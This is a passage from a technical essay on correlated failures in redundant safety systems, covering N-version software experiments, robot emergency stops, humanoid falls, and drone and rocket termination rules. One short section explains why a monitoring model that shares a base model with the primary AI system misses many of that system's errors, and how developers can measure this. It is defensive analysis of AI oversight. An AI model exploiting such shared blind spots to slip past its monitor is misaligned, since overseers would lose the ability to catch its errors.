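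For any one input, two separately drawn programs both fail with probability θ(x)². In operation, though, nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure probability of one program, and E[θ]² is the probability that two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicate.

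Suppose that two separately written programs each have a 0.01 probability of failing on any of the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, and never fail on the rest. Each program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail together with probability 10⁻⁸. The true probability is 0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher, because when one program fails, the input must be a hard one, and the other program then has a 0.01 chance of failing too, rather than 10⁻⁴. A fallback's average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform when the primary system fails.

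The next table keeps the average at 10⁻⁴ and concentrates the difficulty in fewer and fewer inputs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | θ on the hard inputs | One program fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

In the bottom row, every author's program fails on the same inputs, as could happen if the specification omits a case, so a second program adds no protection. Voting can make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of possible programs fail on an input, a majority of three fails on it with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single program.

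The model explains the pattern, but engineers cannot use it to calculate a number for a real project because estimating θ for even one input would require many separately written programs for the same task.

### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the authors work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure probability becomes

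P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. In the earlier example, suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard for method A and 1 per cent are hard for method B, with θ = 0.01 on those inputs. If they are the same inputs, the joint probability is 10⁻⁶ as before. If the two sets overlap only as much as expected by chance, it falls to 10⁻⁸, the value for independence. If they do not overlap, the two programs never fail together.

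Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to divide a set of versions among the available methods. For a system that needs only one of its versions to work, it is best, other things being equal, to spread the versions as evenly as possible across the methods. They found no comparably simple rule for two-out-of-three voting.

Developers seldom know which inputs a method will make difficult, so this is hard to exploit. The review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. A very different method may also be worse, and its extra failures can cancel the gain. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because keeping them apart would have restricted the communication between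 software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

### The dispute with Avizienis and his students

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, repeatedly criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first paper.

The critics said the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, without proper development standards or enough testing. But programs in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates had failed much more often. In Kelly's experiment, the average version failed on 27 per cent of its inputs, although Knight and Leveson concede that those inputs may have been unusually difficult. They add that the 200 acceptance tests were not meant to be the only testing, since the students had already tested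 their own programs.

Avizienis also thought the task was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for a later UCLA study in which teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Knight and Leveson answer that both tasks were tiny by industrial standards, and that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. Their specification described only what the program should do, which left more room for different designs.

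The UCLA group offered that six-language study as evidence of a different result. Its teams had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson point out that nobody had tested those programs for independence, and that faults need not be identical to cause failures on the same input. Some of the joint failures in their own experiment came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. In the UCLA study, tests after acceptance uncovered five more faults, two of which were identical. If test writers overlook the same cases as the programmers, the faults that survive testing will tend to be the shared ones.

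Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is stronger. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph counted only matching wrong answers. Knight and Leveson reply that a program that gives no usable answer has also failed. The right definition depends on what the system controls. The Gothenburg railway set its signals to red when its two programs disagreed, and a train can normally wait safely at a red signal. A moving car, however, cannot simply switch off when its programs disagree.

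In a later project led by NASA, four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to that of the six-language study. The researchers, who included Kelly, ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. After these results, there was no longer a case for assuming independence, though the size of the effect in large industrial programs remains uncertain because no comparable experiment has used them.

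### What a second version is worth without independence

In the same experiments, diversity greatly reduced the average failure rate. In Knight and Leveson's data, it fell from 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004 for a group of three with majority voting, a factor of about 17. In the NASA experiment, it fell from 0.006 to 0.0002, a factor of 30. However, Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. They also cite an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70 per cent of the failures of the first.

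Whether that justifies the cost depends on what else the money could buy. Further testing of one program brings diminishing returns, because the common faults appear early and the rest seldom appear. To be 99 per cent confident that a protection system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need to see about 46,000 demands without a failure. Once testing rarely finds new faults, a second version may reduce risk more cheaply than more work on the first. The case for a second version is fairly strong for a simple shutdown system, in which either version can order the stop. It is weaker for a system that must keep controlling something, because voting and switching between versions add complexity.

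It is much harder to prove how much reliability separately written software adds. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 demands, they will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. That cannot be assumed, so somebody has to test the pair. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in 10⁹ flight hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at such levels. The Airbus A320 has diverse flight-control software, but its certification did not depend on that diversity.

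Even an identical copy of a program sometimes survives a software fault that stops the first. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely coupled machines. The second copy carried on after 82 per cent of software failures. Many of the faults occurred only in a particular state of the operating system or its programs, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. On Ariane 5, by contrast, the value that triggered the fault reached both units. Running a second identical copy therefore offers some protection against timing and memory faults, but almost none against a real-world situation that the program handles wrongly.

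### Programs and judgements from trained models

Language models have made extra versions easier to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are tools that let a language model write, run and correct programs. They combined five such tools with 23 models and three programming languages, and gave each combination the original specification word for word. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

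Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three with majority voting failed 131 times, only a threefold reduction. Of the possible groups, 68 per cent never failed, but the average remained high because some groups contained two or three programs with the same bug. Such bugs appeared in programs written in different languages and with different tools.

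Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Surprisingly, Knight and Leveson found no such weakness behind the shared errors in their 1986 experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that Knight and Leveson's students could email questions and receive corrections, while the agents had only the documents.

A second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covers more varied tasks. In it, 12 language models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30 per cent. Using different models helped much more than using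 different programming languages or prompts.

In both studies, models wrote ordinary programs. An automated system may instead run a trained model directly, with a second model to monitor it or take over. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and also when they were more accurate. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but they may share a larger proportion of them.

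Systems built by separate developers can still make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

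A monitor built on the same base model as the primary system is therefore likely to miss many of the errors it is meant to catch. Developers cannot detect this from the monitor's average accuracy or from a test with randomly planted errors. They need to measure how often the monitor misses the primary model's own mistakes, on inputs that neither model saw in training. They should repeat the measurement after every update, because retraining either model can change which errors the two share.

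These figures come from text questions and short programs, so they do not give a beta factor for models that interpret camera or lidar data. Two such models could still fail on the same scenes. A fixed rule that brakes when radar detects an obstacle within a set distance is unaffected by a vision model's mistakes, but it can stop the vehicle only for hazards that the radar detects.

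## Factory robots and legged robots: a stop circuit outside the robot's control software

Factories stop robot arms with simple, fixed rules. When somebody presses the emergency button or breaks a light beam, a separate circuit cuts power to the motors, whatever the robot's control program is doing. This works well for an arm fixed to the floor. A robot that balances on two legs falls over when its motors lose power, so it needs a different kind of stop, and that stop may depend on the software that has just failed.

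### From the button to the brakes

An emergency stop button usually has two electrical contacts on separate circuits. A light curtain, a row of light beams across the entrance to the robot's work area, usually has two outputs. Both devices connect to a safety controller, a small computer or set of relays that lets the motors have power only while both circuits from each device carry a signal. If either signal disappears, the controller disables the motor drives. The electromagnets that hold the brakes open also lose current, so a spring presses a brake onto each joint.

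A cut wire or a dead power supply therefore stops the arm just as the button does, so the arm and its stop circuit can share a power supply without much harm.

The program that plans the arm's movements is not part of this chain. *Robot stopping functions*, a chapter of an ABB safety manual, describes dedicated safety inputs for two kinds of stop: an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which a sensor can trigger. The manual warns against substituting the emergency stop for other safeguards. An emergency stop helps only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of company rules, requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

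Hobby and research projects often lack this separation. *Hardening HRI Safety with a Deterministic Wrapper* is an online discussion of a simulated robot that stops for pedestrians. One commenter points out that the robot's safety check runs inside the Python controller it supervises. A hang in the controller would therefore disable the check as well.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ mainly in how much of the machine must keep working during and after the stop.

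| Stop category | What happens | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses motor power immediately. | The power cut-off and any mechanical brakes |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, which then loses motor power. | For controlled braking: the drives, their power supply and the motion control. Afterwards: the power cut-off |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine and keep their power. | Everything needed for controlled braking, plus position control and monitoring for as long as the machine stands still |

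In a category 0 stop, a robot arm may leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can, according to the *Glossary* from Universal Robots, which makes small robot arms. The company uses this stop when the safety-related part of the control system develops a fault. This is sensible because a category 0 stop needs very little to work.

In a category 1 stop, the arm normally slows down under control. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, says the servo motors brake the arm for about one second before the controller cuts power to the drives. The braking depends on parts of the primary system, but the power cut does not. *Definitions*, from a Schneider Electric manual for motor drives, calls the controlled braking "not safety-relevant". SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches category 1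 with a drive function called SS1-t, in which a timer triggers the power cut. If the control program has crashed and the arm does not slow down, the timer still triggers the cut, and the arm makes a category 0 stop about a second late.

A category 1 stop can therefore use the primary system to stop the arm more gently, without relying on it for the final stop. This is safe only if nobody can reach the arm during the extra second.

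A control failure can still cause harm during and after a category 2 stop. Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains that the motor keeps its power and all control functions stay active while the drive monitors the motor's position. This suits short pauses in production. But for an emergency stop, IEC 60204-1 allows only category 0 or 1, as JVL's *Emergency stop considerations* notes, and the stop must override every other function.

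### A points test for shared causes

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sets out how engineers should design and assess these circuits. It grades each safety function from performance level (PL) a to e by how often it may fail dangerously. PL d covers rates from one dangerous failure in a million hours down to one in ten million, and the limits for PL e are ten times stricter.

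The standard also sorts circuits into five architecture categories, which have nothing to do with the stop categories:

- **Categories B and 1** have a single channel, so one fault can disable the safety function. Category 1 uses components with a good record.
- **Category 2** adds regular tests to a single channel.
- **Category 3** must keep working after any single fault, which usually requires two channels.
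- **Category 4** must also detect faults early enough, or withstand an accumulation of undetected ones.

Two channels help only if no single cause disables both, so ISO 13849-1 includes a checklist for common-cause failures in Categories 2 to 4. ReeR Safety's *CCF evaluation for redundant architectures* explains that a design must score at least 65 of 100 points. Engineers may then assume that common causes account for no more than about 2 per cent of failures (a beta factor of 0.02). Component makers' guides, such as Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, reproduce the checklist.

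| Measure | Points | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical separation of signal paths | 15 | Wiring and circuit boards |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 | Hardware, and sometimes software |
| Protection against excess voltage, pressure or current | 15 | Power and fluid supplies |
| Well-tried components | 5 | Component quality |
| Analysis of possible failures | 5 | Design process |
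| Training in common-cause failures | 5 | People |
| Protection against electromagnetic interference or contaminated fluid | 25 | Environment |
| Protection against heat, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 | Environment |

Separation, protection of the supplies and the two environmental measures add up to 65 points. A circuit with good wiring, surge protection and shielding can therefore pass even if both channels run the same program. Only the diversity item can directly keep a software fault from reaching both channels. One of Festo's examples of diversity would do this, because it pairs a programmable channel with a hardwired one. Another, which uses components from different manufacturers, might not if both run the same program.

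If each of two channels fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and 2 per cent of those failures have a common cause that disables both, common causes alone disable both channels at a rate of 0.02 × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That rate is low enough for PL d but not for PL e, however quickly the circuit detects its other faults.

### Software in the safety controller

The checklist alone would be a poor defence against software faults, but ISO 13849-1 has separate requirements for them. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the current edition requires a plan for preventing systematic failures in specification, implementation and later changes. The standard also requires developers to review and test safety software at each stage.

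Most modern safety controllers run software, but the manufacturer develops and assesses the controller's internal program separately from the robot's motion software. The engineer who installs the robot then usually builds a short application program from tested blocks, such as "allow motion only if the gate is closed and the stop button is not pressed". According to DGUV, these programs typically only link inputs to outputs with simple logic. Their small size matters at least as much as the separate development, because a reviewer can check every combination of a few inputs but can't do so for a program that plans the movements of a whole arm.

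The standard also lets engineers lower the software requirements by one level when two channels are diverse. This assumes that the channels will seldom fail on the same inputs, but the Knight and Leveson experiment showed that having different people write the programs does not guarantee this. The lower requirements are easier to defend for a few lines of logic than for a complex program.

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. Part 1, which ISO (2025) revised, covers the robot as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers its installation with other equipment. The 2011 edition generally required PL d with a Category 3 architecture for robot safety functions. The 2025 edition specifies more explicitly which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be, and the requirements vary with new classes of robot. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual*, for example, lists the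 emergency stop of one arm as Category 3, PL d, and the function that checks whether the arm is standing still as Category 2, PL d.

These ratings say how reliably a function works when something triggers it. They do not show that the sensor is in the right place.

### How far away the light curtain must be

A person can keep walking while the robot is stopping. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a standard on positioning safeguards, gives the minimum distance between the sensor and the danger zone as

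S = K·T + C.

K is the speed of an approaching person, T is the time from detection until the robot has stopped, and C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before the sensor reacts. With K = 1.6 m/s, roughly a brisk walk, and T = 0.5 s, the person covers 0.8 m. A light curtain that detects objects as narrow as 30 mm has a C of 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 mm, so S is about 0.93 m. A curtain that detects only objects at least 70 mm wide has a C of 850 mm, and S rises to 1.65 m.

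If wear or a heavier load lengthens T to 0.8 s and nobody moves the curtain, a hand could reach the danger zone 0.3 s before the robot stops, even when every part of the safety circuit works as designed.

The same formula gives the curtain distance for a category 1 stop in which the control program fails to slow the arm. Suppose detection takes 0.05 s, the timer runs for one second and the brakes then need 0.4 s. T is then 1.45 s and S is about 2.4 m. Engineers who measure the stopping time only while the software works will put the curtain too close. A drive that monitors the braking and cuts power as soon as the arm fails to slow down can reduce the required distance.

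### Why a walking robot cannot just switch off

A robot arm is fail-safe because its brakes hold it still without power, but a humanoid robot has to be fail-operational until it is on the ground. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that the fall caused by cutting its power may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. David Brandt, chief technology officer of Universal Robots, lists a power failure, a defect and a software fault as possible causes of a fall. He adds in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that some settings may require PL e, the strictest performance level. Brandt may have a commercial interest in this argument because his company sells arms that do not need to balance, but the argument is physically sound.

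A standing robot behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If nothing corrects a small lean θ₀, it grows over time t as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(l/g).

Here l is the height of the robot's centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For l = 1 m, τ is about 0.32 s. A lean of 2 degrees becomes about 3 degrees after 0.3 s and about 23 degrees after 1 s. These angles assume the legs stay stiff. If the knees go limp, the robot collapses sooner.

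The one-second timer that protects people from a faulty arm therefore does not protect them from a falling legged robot. If the balance software crashes at the start of a category 1 stop, the robot may already be falling when the timer runs out. If the software is working but needs more than a second to lower the robot, the timer causes the fall by cutting power.

A fall also enlarges the danger zone. Digit 5, the newest version of the two-legged warehouse robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If it could topple in any direction, its height would have to be added to the 0.93 m from the earlier example. People would then need to stay about 2.7 m from its feet, before allowing for the robot's walking speed.

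### What Agility changed

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes the company's attempts to stop its legged robot, Digit, safely. The third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost contact with the controller. Stopping when the signal is lost, which makes a cut wire harmless on a robot arm, therefore created a new danger on a legged robot.

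Agility next put a safety controller inside the robot to intervene if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to a controlled stop before losing power, even if communication failed. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the new controller provides safety functions at PL d. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

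Its account does not specify which computer keeps Digit balanced during the category 1 stop. If the main control system does, the safety controller can order a stop after a software fault but may not be able to carry it out safely. A PL d rating for the order to stop does not establish that the robot can stop safely after such a fault.

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and says the robot can work near people without barriers. It walks around a person, stops or sits down, depending on how close the person is. TechAU reports that a separate safety controller triggers these responses. Customers won't get early access until the first half of 2027, so there is no operating record yet. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable near people than similar robots on wheels, and a bigger safety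 risk.

Digit 5 detects people using a computing module from the chip designer NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA, the module has a "safety island" that is physically isolated from the main processors and has its own power, clocks and connections. Developers can also run safety-critical software under a separate operating system. These separations remove several shared dependencies that could let one fault disable both systems. The safety island and the main processors are still on the same module and depend on the robot's battery.

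The detection relies on trained models. DGUV points out that ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer describes the sensors only as several types based on vision. Different types can still miss the same person, for example in poor light. Agility is having NVIDIA's accredited inspection laboratory check Digit's safety software and AI components before an outside body certifies the robot. The outside assessment matters because NVIDIA also supplies the module.

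NVIDIA also offers a second source of information, cameras mounted around the workplace that do not share the robot's blind spots. But in NVIDIA's example of an automated forklift loading a trailer, the external system can also switch off part of the forklift's own protection when it detects nobody nearby. Failing to detect a person would then remove a safeguard that might have worked. NVIDIA adds a monitor that restores the forklift's protection if a camera is blocked or the images differ too much from the training data. The arrangement's safety is limited by what that monitor can detect, because a model can also make mistakes on clear, ordinary images.

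### A standard still in draft

No published international standard covers these robots in factories. BSI, the British standards body, has made a case for a new one. It explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation. It covers workplaces closed to the public, so it will not apply to humanoids in shops or homes. A planned second part will cover installing and using the robots. Novanta is helping to draft the standard, and its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says the working group wants to define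 safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that the expert panel expects to publish by mid-2028, well after Digit 5 is due to go on general sale.

Leaving the method open makes sense while designs are changing so quickly, but the standard should require evidence that a robot can reach the ground safely after its main balance software has failed. Otherwise a manufacturer could meet the standard with a robot that reliably responds to a stop command but can't reliably lower itself to the ground.

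### Ways to stop a robot that must balance

**Keeping people away** is the best-proven option. Behind a fence with a locked gate, a robot can lose all power and fall without hitting anyone, and the fence does not depend on the robot's software, battery or sensors. If opening the gate is what cuts the power, the robot must be far enough from the gate to finish falling before anyone can reach it. But fences cost money and take up space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, argues that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own walls, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal.

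**Sitting or kneeling** leaves the robot low and stable enough to lose power safely. It is a good response when a person comes too close and the robot is working normally. It also helps with many hardware faults, if the remaining joints are strong enough. But sitting takes coordinated movement of both legs, so a crash in the balance software, which is itself a reason to stop, can prevent it. A robot carrying a load or standing on a slope may have no safe way to sit.

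The German company Neura Robotics has a fallback for when its humanoid cannot recover its balance. Its founder, David Reger, says the 80 kg robot would collapse onto itself like an imploding building, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished. This should endanger a smaller area than toppling over, but the robot could still hurt somebody standing very close. It also has to detect the problem and fold its joints in time. Passive mechanical damping in the joints could slow the collapse without any software, but it could not choose the direction of the fall.

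**A separate balance controller** could handle a crash of the main software without the need for a fence. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a separate safety controller that handles up to 30 joints, and its *POSITRON Whitepaper* describes "Safe Active Damping", which is meant to keep the robot upright. Synapticon sells this equipment, and both claims come from product descriptions rather than test results.

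The idea resembles the first, simplest version of the Shuttle's Backup Flight System. A backup for a humanoid would only need to lower the robot to the floor, not walk, carry boxes or recognise shelves, and a smaller program is easier to check. But it would have to take over within a few tenths of a second, much faster than a Shuttle crew could. It would also use the same legs, motors and battery as the main software, and probably the same motion sensors. On a wet floor, both might fail because the robot's feet can't grip.

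Manufacturers could test such a controller by halting the main computer at random moments while the robot walks, turns and lifts, and counting how often the backup gets the robot down without hitting a nearby dummy. They should also make the main computer send plausible but wrong commands, because a backup that detects only missing commands would not catch those. Thousands of trials in simulation and a smaller number on real robots would give a rough beta factor for the faults tested.

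For many warehouse jobs, wheels are simpler than legs. Dexmate, a California company, puts the battery and electronics of its two-armed robots in a heavy wheeled base. The robots cannot climb stairs, but most carts already used in warehouses can't either. Dexmate's co-founder, Yuzhe Qin, told the Wall Street Journal that the robot will not fall. If the base is stable in every position of the arms, the robot can brake and switch off much as a factory arm does.

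## Drones and rockets: rules that name an independent way to end the flight

European drone rules and US launch rules both require a way to end the flight that is separate from the system that steers. A multirotor drone falls when its motors lose power, much as a legged robot does, but aviation rules accept the fall as a way to end a flight because the operator decides in advance where the drone may come down. Launch operators have long relied on the same idea, destroying a rocket that strays so that the debris falls on an area they have kept clear.

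### What the European drone classes require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1058* created two classes of drone, C5 and C6, for flights that need only a declaration from the operator. The pilot of an untethered C5 drone must have a means of ending the flight that is "reliable, predictable and independent from the automatic flight control and guidance system". Activating it must also not depend on that system, so a button that sends its command through the autopilot would not qualify. The device must force the drone down and prevent it from flying any further horizontally under power.

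C6 drones can fly at up to 50 metres per second and must have a function that keeps them inside a programmed volume of air. Their termination device must be independent of both that function and the autopilot. This is sensible because the pilot most needs to bring a drone down when it has escaped its programmed limits.

A manufacturer can also sell a kit that converts a class C3 drone into a C5. The kit is not allowed to change the drone's software, so the manufacturer cannot add the cut-off as a new routine in the autopilot. The kit can contain its own software.

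Manufacturers that follow the official European standards may assess their own C5 and C6 drones, so it matters how those standards define independence. *Aerospace series* (2023), a draft from the European standards body CEN, requires that no failure can both make termination necessary and prevent it. This is less strict than complete separation, because the flight control and termination systems may share a part if its failure brings the drone down on the spot. But the draft counts power supplies and fuses as part of the flight control system, so a manufacturer must include a shared battery in its analysis.

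The draft also covers the pilot's decision to use the device. Experience has shown that pilots may hesitate for fear of losing the drone. A C5 drone must therefore have something to soften the impact, such as a parachute, which protects people below and makes the decision easier.

### Containment and the meaning of "no single failure"

Operators whose flights don't fit a standard scenario need an individual authorisation. They usually support their application with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024) covers containment, which means keeping a stray drone away from people outside the planned area. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

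The method divides the ground and air into three zones. The drone should stay inside the operational volume. A ground risk buffer surrounds that volume, and a drone may crash there if the operator ends its flight. The adjacent area begins beyond the buffer and extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at full speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. The size of the drone and the number of people in the adjacent area help determine which of three levels of containment the operator needs.

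| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operational volume | No *probable* single failure may cause it, or its probability must be below 10⁻³ per flight hour | Same as low | No *remote* single failure may cause it, or its probability must be below 10⁻⁴ per flight hour |
| Leaving the ground risk buffer | No design requirement | No single failure may cause it, and critical software must follow a recognised development standard | Same as medium |
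| Evidence | A declaration, based on a design appraisal and tests of the termination procedure | Supporting evidence, typically tests, analysis, simulation and design review | EASA verifies the design, and the national authority or a body it designates checks the rest |

A probable failure is one that engineers expect to happen at least once in an item's life. A remote failure is unlikely in the life of any one drone but may happen several times across all drones of that type.

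A programming mistake does not count as a failure under the "no single failure" rule. EASA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a component working as intended, such as a receiver breaking, and adds that errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves. The rules deal with errors separately, by requiring developers to follow a recognised development standard for software and electronic hardware whose errors "could directly lead" the drone outside the buffer. That clause regulates how developers write the software but does not require a second, different program.

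Independent termination largely removes the need to apply this clause to the autopilot. If a separate device will end the flight, an autopilot bug alone can't take the drone out of the buffer. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022) therefore treats both the single-failure rule and the software rule as met if the termination system is properly segregated. An operator can then use an ordinary commercial autopilot without showing how its maker developed the code. For a small company, this is probably the strongest practical reason to fit a separate cut-off.

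SORA also allows weaker containment when the primary system is more reliable. It grades each operation from I to VI, and higher grades require more evidence that the drone will stay under control. For example, a drone up to 3 metres across, flying near an area with 4,000 unsheltered people per square kilometre and no large crowds, needs medium containment at grade II but only low containment at grade IV. Low containment has no single-failure rule for the buffer, so there may be no independent device to catch a mistake in the autopilot's software. The trade is reasonable if the extra evidence covers that software.

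### One drone with a separate receiver and power cut-off

Suppose a company surveys farmland with a grade II drone. Besides the normal control link, the drone carries a second radio receiver connected to a switch between the battery and the motors. The pilot has a separate handheld unit with one button, which works on a different frequency band. This follows EASA's design checklist, which requires a separate receiver, a separate trigger on the ground and a separate band. The drone and its cut-off still have several things in common:

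| Shared | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Battery | A dead battery brings the drone down at once, which is acceptable. A sagging one might disable the cut-off's receiver while the motors keep turning. |
| Position information | If the drone is too far away to see, the pilot relies on the position it reports. An error there could hide the need to press the button. |
| Radio conditions | Separate bands protect against ordinary interference, but a powerful transmitter or a deliberate jammer may block both. |
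| Pilot | A pilot who is distracted, or reluctant to lose the drone, may act too late. |
| Airframe and weather | A strong wind can push the drone out of its planned area and carry it further as it falls. |

EASA allows the cut-off to share the drone's battery because losing power normally makes the drone crash inside the permitted area. It requires that a wrong voltage or reversed polarity not both let the drone leave that area and disable the cut-off. If the cut-off works automatically, it needs its own positioning system, which may use the same technology as the drone's. Two satellite navigation receivers would meet this requirement, although one jammer could make both give wrong positions or none at all.

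EASA then estimates how often such a drone would escape. At grade II, the pilot loses control less than once in 100 flight hours. EASA assumes that at most a tenth of these events take the drone out of the operational volume, which gives 10⁻³ per hour, and it credits the cut-off with a failure probability below 10⁻²:

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ escapes per flight hour.

EASA states the cut-off's figure per flight hour, but the multiplication makes sense only if that figure is the chance that the cut-off doesn't work when needed. The multiplication also assumes that nothing causes both failures. With the beta factor formula from the first section, if 5 per cent of escapes from the operational volume also disable the cut-off, the rate rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is six times worse. The same beta factor made the result about 50 times worse in the earlier example, where the fallback failed only once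 in 1,000 demands. The increase is smaller here because EASA claims much less reliability for the cut-off.

The company must trigger the device successfully at least ten times on the bench, ten times on the ground after installation and 20 times in flight. If the device fails any test, the company must find the cause and start again from the bench tests. These 40 successes alone would not establish a 1 per cent failure probability, because a device that failed 7 per cent of the time would still pass the whole series about once in 18 attempts.

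EASA also requires as many end-to-end activations as the device will perform in its whole life, including routine checks. For a drone checked on each of 300 flying days, that is at least 300 activations, about the number needed to support the 1 per cent figure with 95 per cent confidence. But these are repeated trials of one device on one drone, which reveal wear well but are much less useful for finding an unusual combination of voltage, position and interference.

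### How US rules separate a rocket's destruct system

A rocket carries far more energy than a drone, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets much stricter requirements for rockets, currently in Part 450 of the federal aviation and space regulations. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft guide to those rules, explains that the required quality of the flight safety system depends on how many casualties are expected if a particular failure happens. An operator that relies on ending the flight needs a "highly reliable" system if the average is above 0.01 casualties in uncontrolled areas. If the average is between 0.001 and 0.01, the system can meet a less demanding standard.

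The older Part 417 is more explicit about design. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires an analysis showing that the termination system has a predicted reliability of 0.999 at the 95 per cent confidence level. Part 450 keeps that target for highly reliable systems. Proving this reliability by testing alone would take nearly 3,000 activations without a failure, so engineers also rely on component tests and analysis. They must look for single points of failure and for "sneak circuits", unintended electrical paths that could block the system or set it off.

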